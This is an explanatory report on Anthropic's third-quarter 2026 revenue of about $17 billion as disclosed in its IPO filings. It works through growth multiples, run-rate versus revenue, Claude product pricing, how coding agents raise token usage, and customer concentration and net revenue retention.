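# Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026

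## What did Anthropic report for the third quarter of 2026?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses use to write software and do other office work. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021 to focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. It is a public benefit corporation, so by law it must weigh its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside its shareholders' financial interests. It had a staff of 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

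Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), about twelve times the $1,382 million in the same quarter a year earlier and about 3.7 times its revenue for all of 2025. The company launched Claude in early 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year. Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

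Anthropic published the figure on 2 November 2026, in an amended version of the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the amounts to the nearest million, including $11,555 million for the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $17 billion, $11.6 billion and $1.4 billion for the same three quarters. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33,242 million, including $16,286 million from the first half.

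### The filings of 26 October and 2 November

Before a company can sell shares to the public for the first time in the United States, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The usual form is the S-1, which sets out the company's accounts, its business and the risks of owning its shares. Companies often file several amended versions, each called an S-1/A, because the S-1 normally becomes public before they have settled the price.

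Anthropic said on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) a week later. Both covers give the exchange as Nasdaq and the symbol as ANT, but leave the share price blank. Anthropic had not yet listed when the amendment appeared, and The Straits Times expected the listing later in November.

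The October accounts ended at 30 June and gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) multiplied that by the earlier quarter's revenue of $197 million, from the same document, to get about $16.9 billion. Anthropic had also shown prospective investors a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion in mid-October, which the press had reported.

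Some observers still suspected the company of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unrealistic because Anthropic filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, too soon to have prepared full statements to the standard of an S-1. The ratio supports that view. Even allowing for rounding, 86 times $197 million is between $16.8 billion and $17.1 billion, so readers could calculate the missing number to within about 1%.

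The November amendment replaced the half-year accounts with accounts for the nine months to 30 September and added a seventh quarter to the quarterly tables. Rijo and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) both report that the new interim statements are unaudited. This is normal for interim periods, though annual accounts in an S-1 must carry an outside accountant's audit opinion. The amendment's cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on the accuracy of the prospectus.

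However, the revenue figures changed little as they became more formal, which is somewhat reassuring. For the second quarter, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a company forecast of $10.9 billion. In August, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the preliminary result was more than $11.5 billion, and the filed figure was $11,555 million. For the third quarter, the preliminary figure was $16.8 billion and the filed figure was $16,956 million, a difference of less than 1%.

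### Revenue, run-rate revenue and operating income

The $17 billion is revenue under US accounting rules. It counts what customers owe for the service they received in the completed quarter, before Anthropic subtracts any of its own costs.

Run-rate revenue, a different measure that AI companies often quote, scales sales from a recent short period up to a year. Anthropic's customers pay either by usage or by fixed subscription. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage charges by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. The result is what a year's revenue would be if sales continued at their current pace, but customers have not yet paid for that year, and their usage could rise or fall.

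Run-rate and revenue differ widely at a company growing this fast. Anthropic's run-rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web, but its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. The run-rate is about twice as high because it scales up the last weeks of the year, when revenue was much higher than in the early months. The two measures are often confused. GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* compares a run-rate of $47 billion in May 2026 with "roughly $10bn in revenue in all of 2025". The 2025 figure is more than double the revenue in Anthropic's accounts and is probably a run-rate mislabelled as revenue.

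The $47 billion run-rate from May is an annualized figure, so comparing it directly with the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue would wrongly suggest a collapse. Multiplying quarterly revenue by four gives about $46 billion a year for the second quarter, close to May's run-rate, and about $68 billion for the third. This conversion is rough because Anthropic calculates its run-rate from the most recent weeks, while quarterly revenue covers three months. Anthropic left its official run-rate for the end of October blank in the November amendment.

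Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before financing items and tax. Anthropic had operating income of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, gives the third-quarter loss as $536 million, but subtracting the first-half loss of $693 million from the nine-month loss of $1.26 billion leaves $567 million. Adjusted operating income is Anthropic's own version of the measure, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges.

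### Revenue by quarter

The twelvefold figure compares two quarters and leaves out the three between them, which are needed to judge when the growth happened. Press reports supply most of the amounts. Fortune gives $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 and $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure agrees with the half-year total, since $16,286 million less $11,555 million for the second quarter leaves $4,731 million.

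Revenue for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 can be calculated from other figures. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1,206% higher than in the same months of 2025. Dividing the 2026 figure of $33,242 million by 13.06 gives about $2,545 million for those nine months of 2025. Subtracting the second and third quarters ($787 million and $1,382 million) leaves about $376 million for the first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, read the same $376 million directly from the quarterly table in the October filing. Subtracting the nine-month total from the year's $4,585 million leaves about $2,040 million for the fourth quarter.

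| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Multiple of the previous quarter | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about 376 | 1.91 | n/a | Derived; agrees with Parekh |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 2.09 | n/a | Fortune |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 1.76 | n/a | Rijo |
| Q4 2025 | about 2,040 | 1.48 | 10.4 | Derived from the 2025 total |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 2.32 | 12.6 | Derived from the half-year total; agrees with Fortune |
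| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 2.44 | 14.7 | Rijo |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 1.47 | 12.3 | Rijo |

The multiples are calculated from the revenue column. Those that compare the first and fourth quarters of 2025 with 2024 use Cape Fear Advisors' figure of $197 million for the end of that year.

### How four quarters multiply to twelve

Growth compounds, so the change over a year is the product of the changes in its four quarters. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 the sum runs:

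1.48 × 2.32 × 2.44 × 1.47 ≈ 12.3

Much of the twelvefold growth came in the first half of 2026, when quarterly revenue rose from about $2 billion to more than $11 billion, a factor of about 5.7. The last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 together contributed a factor of about 2.2. Had revenue grown at that slower pace in all four quarters, it would have ended the year a little under five times as high instead of twelve, which would still be extraordinary for a company with more than a billion dollars of quarterly revenue.

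Nolan reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter. Revenue had grown at almost the same rate, about 48%, in the last quarter of 2025, and the two fastest quarters in the table came immediately afterwards. Across the table's seven quarters, growth ranged from roughly 50% to 140% a quarter with no steady trend, and seven quarters are too few to show which end of that range is typical.

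The quarters rank differently by dollars added. Anthropic added about $0.7 billion of quarterly revenue in the last quarter of 2025, $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.8 billion in the second and $5.4 billion in the third. The third quarter of 2026 added about eight times as much as the last quarter of 2025 while growing at the same percentage rate. But as Cape Fear Advisors point out, it was also the first quarter on record to add less than the quarter before. This is arguably a stronger sign of a slowdown, at least for that quarter, than a falling percentage, which is expected as the base grows.

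### "Twelve times as much" and "up more than 1,100%"

News reports described the same change in several ways, so their numbers can look inconsistent. If revenue is *m* times what it was, it has increased by (*m* − 1) × 100%, so revenue that doubles is up 100%. Revenue of $16,956 million is 12.27 times $1,382 million, an increase of 1,127%, which is the figure MarketWatch uses. The Straits Times rounds this to "more than 1,100 per cent".

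Mixing the two forms can mislead readers. Deutscher describes the quarter's revenue as more than 11 times *more* than a year earlier. This is literally correct, since the increase alone was 11.27 times the old amount, but many readers will take it to mean 11 times as much. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) says nine-month revenue grew "by 13 times" to $33.2 billion. That total was 13 times the old amount, so the increase was 12 times the old amount.

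Rounding also causes small differences between reported growth figures. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that revenue rose 1,300% from $1.16 billion, making it 14 times as large. Nolan gives about 13.5 times for the same period, after rounding the earlier half-year's revenue up to $1.2 billion.

The twelvefold growth in the title compares revenue in the third quarter of 2026 with revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Two other periods had similar growth. Revenue for the full year 2025 was about 12 times that of 2024, and revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 12.6 times that of the first quarter of 2025.

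### The small base of 2025

However the growth is expressed, the calculation divides by third-quarter 2025 revenue of $1,382 million. Because this divisor is small, the result is large and sensitive to changes in it. If Anthropic's revenue had been $100 million higher in that quarter, the multiple would have been 11.4 instead of 12.3. An extra $100 million in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised the multiple only from 12.27 to 12.34.

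Twelvefold growth is also hard to repeat from a larger base. Another such year would require revenue of about $208 billion in the third quarter of 2027. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by MarketWatch, that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and cannot promise that it will grow at all. Most prospectuses include similar warnings, but the amount of revenue needed to repeat this growth makes a slowdown close to certain.

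The year-on-year multiple had already peaked at about 14.7 in the second quarter of 2026, when Parekh recorded growth of 1,368%. It fell by about a sixth, to about 12.3, in the third quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter, but this was 1.47 times the previous quarter's revenue, compared with 1.76 times in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue grew by a factor of 1.48 in the fourth quarter of 2025, so Anthropic would need about $25 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to keep the multiple at 12.3. To match it in the first quarter of 2027, revenue would have to reach about $58 billion, because the comparison would then be with a quarter in which the 2026 surge had already begun.

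## Which products brought in the revenue?

Usage-based charges for Claude brought in about $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fixed subscription fees brought in the other $6.9 billion, or 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay, and several of its products earn money both ways. One programmer may pay a flat $20 a month for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while another at a large company pays for each unit of text the tool processes. The split is therefore a better guide to how spending grew than to which product caused the growth.

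### Products and prices

Anthropic's basic product is access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's own software send text to Claude and receive text back. A retailer might use the API to run a customer service bot. Anthropic charges by the token, the small unit of text that its models read and write. Customers can buy access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, shows the same list price at all four.

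The price depends on the model. These are the list prices per million tokens in November 2026:

| Model | Input (text Claude reads) | Output (text Claude writes) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 | Sorting, extracting and routing text in bulk |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Faster, cheaper everyday tasks |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Complex coding and professional work |
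| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | The hardest and longest projects |

The two cheaper models' prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5* pages. Output costs five times as much as input for every model, and Fable costs up to 80 times as much as Haiku, so two customers who use the same number of tokens can pay very different amounts. Some of these prices are lower than they were in the third quarter. Fable cost $10 for input and $50 for output until 9 November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

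Customers don't always pay list price. Anthropic charges less for text that a customer sends repeatedly and for work that can wait, and twice as much for a faster version of Fable. Large customers often buy tokens in advance at a discount. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic firmly resists giving them further discounts once they have used up those tokens.

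Claude Code is an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. It reads a company's existing code, edits files, runs tests and presents the changes for review. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and one of Claude Cowork, which does similar work in office files and applications, in January 2026. Anthropic says in its S-1 that early adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The plans below include both agents, and developers can also run Claude Code on the API and pay by the token.

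| Plan | Monthly price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited use, without Claude Code |
| Pro | $20, or $17 if paid yearly | More use, with Claude Code |
| Max | $100 | Five times Pro's use |
| Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly use |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 if paid yearly | Central billing and administration |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 if paid yearly | More use per person |
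| Enterprise | $20 a seat, plus use at API rates | Security and access controls |

The individual prices come from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page, and the Team and Enterprise prices come from the price tracker ChangeRadar's August 2026 record, *Claude · Anthropic*. Free users bring in no revenue directly because Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

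Unlike the other plans, the Enterprise plan charges a small fee for each seat and then the API price for everything the customer's staff do with Claude, so the bill has no fixed ceiling unless the customer sets one. A Pro subscriber who reaches the plan's limit has to wait, upgrade or buy extra use. Enterprise seat fees presumably count as subscription revenue, and metered use as consumption-based revenue.

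### Consumption and subscriptions

Consumption-based revenue was about 83% of the total in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026. The figures come from a note to the accounts, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users").

| Period | Consumption ($ billion) | Subscriptions ($ billion) | Consumption share | Basis |
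|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 3.80 | 0.79 | 83% | 华尔街见闻 |
| First half of 2026 | 13.06 | 3.22 | 80% | 华尔街见闻 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 13.2 | about 3.7 | 78% | Derived |
| First nine months of 2026 | 26.3 | 6.9 | 79% | Sacra |

The third-quarter figures are the nine-month figures minus the first-half figures. Sacra rounds to the nearest $0.1 billion, but this adds little error because the two parts must add up to the quarter's known total.

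Consumption provided between about 76% and 85% of the growth. The exact share depends on how revenue was split in the third quarter of 2025, when the total was $1.4 billion. Consumption revenue reached about $13.2 billion a year later, so it rose by about $11.8 billion if it had made up all of the earlier total, and by about $13.2 billion if it had made up none of it. Total revenue rose by $15.6 billion. If the split in that earlier quarter resembled the split for 2025 as a whole, consumption provided about 78% of the growth.

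Subscriptions grew faster in percentage terms, however. They brought in more in the third quarter of 2026 ($3.7 billion) than in the whole first half ($3.2 billion), while consumption revenue only slightly exceeded its first-half total. Price cuts explain a little of this difference. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Even if that reduction was entirely in consumption revenue, consumption's share of the total would have been only about 79% without the cuts.

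Subscriptions' share of revenue has risen in each period since 2025, from 17% to about 22%, although an analyst named Rolfes expected subscriptions to disappear as customers moved to agents and metered use. Rolfes made that forecast in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the S-1 became public, and it may still prove correct.

The consumption share differs from the share that comes from businesses, partly because independent developers who pay for the API are individuals whose spending counts as consumption. 华尔街见闻 describes 80% of revenue as metered sales to enterprises and concludes that individual subscribers must provide less than 20%. That is reasonable for subscriptions in the first half, since the remaining 20% also includes Team and Enterprise fees. Anthropic does not publish revenue from individual plans separately, so their share could be anywhere below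 about 22% in the third quarter.

Anthropic also doesn't publish the number of paying subscribers. Subscription revenue of $3.7 billion in a quarter is about $1.2 billion a month, which could come from roughly 62 million people on Pro, 6 million on Ultra, or any mixture of individuals and company seats in between.

### How agents increase use

A person using a chatbot reads each answer before deciding what to ask next, so their reading speed limits how much text the model processes, but agents remove most of that limit.

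When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the program sends the request to a model, along with instructions and some of the code. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the record back to the model for the next action. This repeats until the tests pass or the program stops without a fix, so one request from the developer may lead to hundreds of requests to Anthropic's models.

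Each of these calls also tends to be larger than the last, because the agent resends the record of earlier steps, which the model needs to choose the next one. Anthropic reduces the cost by caching (storing) text the model has already processed and charging less to read it again. On Opus 5.5, reading a token from the cache costs a twentieth of the normal input price. Even so, cached text makes up most of the cost of agentic and coding work, according to an Anthropic statement reported in *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026).

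Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic says on its *Claude Fable* page that the model can work for days at a time, delegating parts of a project to "sub-agents" and checking its own work. Each sub-agent makes its own series of calls. Revenue from customers who pay by the token can therefore grow without any new users, because people can delegate more or longer tasks and each task can involve more agents.

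### A worked example

Comparing a short chat exchange with a long coding task shows how large the difference can be. Both use Opus 5.5 through the API at list prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives these prices per million tokens as $4 for input, $20 for output, $5 for cache writes and $0.20 for cache reads.

The token counts are illustrative assumptions. The chat exchange has 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The coding task takes 200 calls and begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each call adds 1,500 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and 1,000 from the files or test results that come back.

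From the second call onwards, the model reads everything already in the cache. Over the whole task this comes to:

199 × 20,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 198) = 33,531,500 tokens

| | Tokens (assumed) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat exchange** | | | |
| Input | 2,000 | $4.00 | $0.008 |
| Output | 500 | $20.00 | $0.010 |
| Total | | | **$0.018** |
| **Coding task** | | | |
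| Cache writes | 318,500 | $5.00 | $1.59 |
| Cache reads | 33,531,500 | $0.20 | $6.71 |
| Output | 100,000 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | | | **$10.30** |

The coding task costs about 570 times as much as the chat exchange, although a person made one request in each case. The model wrote 200 times as much text for the coding task, and rereading accounts for most of the remaining difference. Without caching, the coding task would cost about $137.

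The same task with 100 calls would cost $3.69, about 2.8 times as much for twice as many calls. In practice, agents often summarise old material to keep the record short, so the cost rises less than this.

The assumptions probably overstate the role of cached text. The task would have cost about $21 at the prices of the previous model, Opus 5, so moving to Opus 5.5 saves a little over half. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims a saving of about 40% on typical workloads, which already includes the effect of the new model using fewer tokens. The price of cache reads fell the most, so typical work must rely on them less than this example does.

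Real tasks vary widely in size. Anthropic says that one early tester of Opus 5.5 completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which probably took far more than 200 calls. In a biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 220,000 tokens each. A token count alone is a poor guide to revenue because the price depends on the type of token. At Opus 5.5 prices, 210 million tokens would cost $42 if all were cache reads and $4,200 if all were output.

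### Limits on the effect

The mechanism works best when customers pay for what they use. Two of the coding tasks above would cost more at API prices than a month of Pro, but a Pro subscriber who runs them within the plan's limits pays nothing extra. Anthropic earns more from these subscribers only if they upgrade or buy more use. Max costs five times as much as Pro for five times the use, and Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly use, so heavy users get no volume discount by upgrading.

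Companies can also cap their spending with shared team budgets, which Anthropic added to its Enterprise plan in October 2026 (*Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026). A shared budget lets some employees run long tasks while keeping the total predictable. This helps customers who worry about large bills, but it limits how much revenue can grow through metered pricing.

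Falling prices have a similar effect. If a task costs 40% less, customers must run about 67% more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. They may well do so, since some jobs become worth delegating only at the lower price. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, too late for third-quarter revenue to show whether usage rose that much.

### Spending by Claude Code's heaviest users

Anthropic's filing contains one direct comparison between coding and other work. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, 华尔街见闻 reports. That suggests they spent nearly $1,500 a month, enough for about seven of the $10.30 coding tasks every working day.

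This finding concerns individual users, while a "customer" in Anthropic's accounts is usually a whole organisation. It also compares the heaviest coding users with the *average* of everyone who does not code. The typical Claude Code user may spend far less than those heavy users, and the heaviest users of other Claude products may spend far more than $75. The summary at the top of the 华尔街见闻 article overstates the finding by leaving out the 5% and saying that enterprise users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users.

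Claude Code may not be the reason its users spend more. Companies probably give it first to the engineers with the most work to delegate, who might have used Claude heavily in any form. Still, a fairly small number of programmers could account for a large part of Enterprise revenue, since five people who each spend 20 times the non-coding average bring in as much as 100 average non-coding users.

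### Claude Code's share of revenue

Anthropic has occasionally published run-rate revenue for Claude Code alone, including more than $500 million in 2025 and more than $2.5 billion in early 2026. In between, the tool reached $1 billion within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

Claude Code was still a minority of the business in early 2026. Futurum Group put Anthropic's run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. On those figures, Claude Code provided about 18% of the February total. If its own run-rate was still near $1 billion at the end of 2025, it provided about 30% of the increase and grew considerably faster than the rest of the company.

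Claude Code's $2.5 billion run-rate dates from early 2026, before most of the year's growth. Third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year. If Claude Code grew only as fast as the company, about fivefold, its share would still be about 18%. To provide half the revenue, its run-rate would have had to grow almost 14-fold, to about $34 billion. The true share may well lie between 18% and half, but this is a wide range, and the split between consumption and subscriptions does not narrow it because Claude Code earns both kinds of revenue.

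Several observers give coding most of the credit. Parekh writes that Claude Code and Cowork drove all of Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, links Anthropic's lead in profitable AI sales to Claude Code's success with software developers. This explanation fits the timing, the high spending of the heaviest users and the fact that most revenue is metered. But Anthropic's accounts do not support Parekh's stronger claim, because they do not list revenue for either product.

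Claude Code's run-rate could understate or overstate Anthropic's revenue from coding. Other companies build programming tools on Claude's API, and what they pay counts as API revenue even though the work is coding. But a Pro subscriber who mainly uses Claude to write letters pays a fee that also covers Claude Code, and Anthropic would have to decide how much of that fee to attribute to the tool.

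There is good evidence that metered use produced at least three-quarters of the twelvefold increase. It is reasonable to think that coding agents were the largest single reason for this use, but Anthropic has not published enough figures to tell whether they caused a third of the growth or most of it. Product figures may become harder to separate, because in September 2026 the company began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude chat application. Users can now start with a simple question and hand over a long task in the same conversation.

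## Which customers drove the increase?

Large business customers produced most of Anthropic's growth, and most of the added revenue probably came from customers who were already using Claude a year earlier. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but their share was down to 21% in the third quarter.

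### Customers by size

Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. A year earlier, only 950 customers had reached $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Sacra puts the revenue from the 11,900 larger customers at $26.1 billion. Anthropic's total revenue for the same twelve months was about $35.3 billion, the sum of the last quarter of 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. That leaves about $9.2 billion from some 40 million smaller customers.

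| Spending in the twelve months to 30 September 2026 | Customers | Revenue ($ billion) | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | more than 11,900 | 26.1 | about $2.2 million |
| – of these, over $1 million | more than 1,900 | not published | n/a |
| – of these, over $10 million | about 250 | not published | n/a |
| Under $100,000 | about 40 million | about 9.2 | about $230 |

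The averages are calculated from the other columns, and neither describes a typical customer. About 10,000 of the 11,900 large customers spent less than $1 million. The five largest spent at least $8.3 billion in total, and excluding them lowers the average for large customers from $2.2 million to about $1.5 million.

The average of $230 per smaller customer is slightly less than the price of a year of the $20-a-month Pro plan. The group includes businesses that spent tens of thousands of dollars, so the typical individual probably paid less than $230. Many people also subscribed partway through the year or cancelled after a month or two.

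The spending tiers give a range for how much the top 250 customers spent. The five largest spent at least $8.3 billion and the other 245 at least $10 million each, for a total of at least about $10.8 billion. The remaining large customers must have spent at least $2.7 billion to qualify for their tiers, which leaves at most about $23.5 billion for the top 250. These 250 organisations, out of 40 million customers, therefore supplied between about 30% and 66% of all revenue.

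Customers in the $100,000 tier accounted for 72% to 80% of the growth in Anthropic's twelve-month revenue, which rose by about $32.5 billion, from $2.7 billion to $35.3 billion. The share is a range because it depends on how much the tier's 950 customers in 2025 spent. If they supplied all of the earlier revenue, the tier's revenue grew by $23.4 billion. If each spent only the minimum, it grew by $26 billion.

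Earlier counts of large customers used annualised spending, so they could include recent customers who had not yet paid the full amount. Anthropic (2025) said in September 2025 that the number of accounts worth over $100,000 in run-rate revenue had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. According to Futurum Group, the number of customers spending $1 million on an annualised basis rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 in early April. The 1,900 customers in the prospectus had actually spent $1 million within twelve months, so an annualised count for September would probably be higher.

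### Net revenue retention

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at 30 September 2026, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. The measure counts customers who left during the year as spending zero and excludes those who joined.

Here is an invented example with four customers:

| Customer | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Included |
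|---|---|---|---|
| A extends Claude from one team to the whole company | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | Yes |
| B gives its developers more work to delegate | $100,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| C moves to a rival | $100,000 | $0 | Yes |
| D signs up in 2026 | $0 | $900,000 | No |

Customers A, B and C spent $300,000 in the first period and $2,700,000 in the second, so net revenue retention is 900%. With D, the total is $3,600,000, twelve times the starting amount. One of the three original customers left and another grew less than ninefold, but A's increase offset both. Net revenue retention can therefore be 900% even when many customers leave.

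Analysts had expected existing customers to contribute much less. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% and thought it could assume at most 170% until the prospectus appeared. At 140%, the customers Anthropic had in late 2025 would have supplied only about $1.9 billion of third-quarter revenue, and new customers would have had to supply about $15 billion.

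### Existing and new customers

If the 900% figure compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 and covers all customers, existing customers accounted for roughly 71% of the increase. For every dollar of revenue in the earlier quarter, Anthropic had $12.27 in the later one, with $9 from existing customers and $3.27 from new ones. Existing customers had already been spending the first dollar, so they added $8 of the $11.27 increase.

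In total, existing customers would have supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion and new customers about $4.5 billion. Without the customers who signed up during the year, revenue would still have grown ninefold.

US accounting rules do not define net revenue retention. Companies choose which customers to include and whether to compare months, quarters or whole years. These choices change the result:

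| Assumption | Revenue from existing customers ($ billion) | Revenue from new customers ($ billion) | Existing customers' share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, third quarter against third quarter | 12.4 | 4.5 | 71% |
| All customers, twelve months against twelve months | 24.7 | 10.6 | 67% |
| Usage-based revenue only, third quarter against third quarter | 10.6 | 6.4 | 59% |

The last row assumes that usage-based charges made up 83% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, as they did over that whole year, and that existing subscribers' fees stayed flat. If "about 900%" was rounded from a figure between 850% and 950%, the 71% in the top row could be anywhere from 67% to 75%. Existing customers supplied more than half of the growth in every case, and about two-thirds is a reasonable central estimate.

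An "existing" customer could still have been small or new to Claude in 2025. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers. Even if they had accounted for all of that quarter's revenue, they would have paid an average of only about $4,600 each. Many were presumably trying Claude out in one team or one product. A company that ran a small trial in 2025 and gave Claude to its whole staff in 2026 counts as an existing customer, though most managers would call that a new purchase. If someone paid with a personal card in 2025 and then persuaded their employer to sign a contract, the employer may count as a new customer.

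These small beginnings also help explain how the number of large customers could rise 12.5-fold while most growth came from existing customers. A customer whose spending grew ninefold would pass $100,000 in the later year after spending just over $11,000 in the earlier one. Many of the roughly 11,000 additions to the top tier were probably already Anthropic customers.

The consulting firm Deloitte shows how large a single account can be. It has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. At the Enterprise plan's list price of $20 a month, that many seats would cost about $113 million a year before usage charges. Deloitte may pay less, and it may not have bought a seat for everyone. Once a company has given Claude to all its staff, its spending can grow only if they use it more, which is why heavy use of Claude Code matters.

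Anthropic may also have few very large companies left to sign up. Eight of the ten largest US companies by revenue were customers by February 2026, according to a company statement in Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Growth from companies of that size now depends mainly on existing customers spending more.

### The five largest customers

Anthropic depended heavily on two customers in 2025. Each supplied 12% of revenue, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (roughly, "Anthropic's prospectus confesses everything", 2026). QbitAI also cites an earlier report in The Information that the two largest customers accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 30%, of Anthropic's run-rate when it was about $4 billion.

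No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25%, or $8.3 billion, which is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025. In the third quarter, the top five accounted for 21%, or about $3.6 billion.

| Period | Customers | Share of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Two largest | about 30% (of run-rate) | QbitAI, citing The Information |
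| Full year 2025 | Two largest | about 24% | QbitAI, citing Reuters |
| First half of 2026 | Five largest | about 29% | Derived |
| First nine months of 2026 | Five largest | about 25% | Sacra |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Five largest | about 21% | Derived from Sacra |

The first-half figure comes from subtracting the third-quarter amount from the nine-month amount, assuming the same five customers led in both periods. Because the published shares are rounded, the figure could be from about 28% to 31%.

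This decline offers some reassurance to investors who worry about reliance on a few customers. The top five accounted for at most 23% of the increase, even if they had spent nothing a year earlier. Losing one of them in the third quarter would have cost Anthropic about $700 million on average, but revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter.

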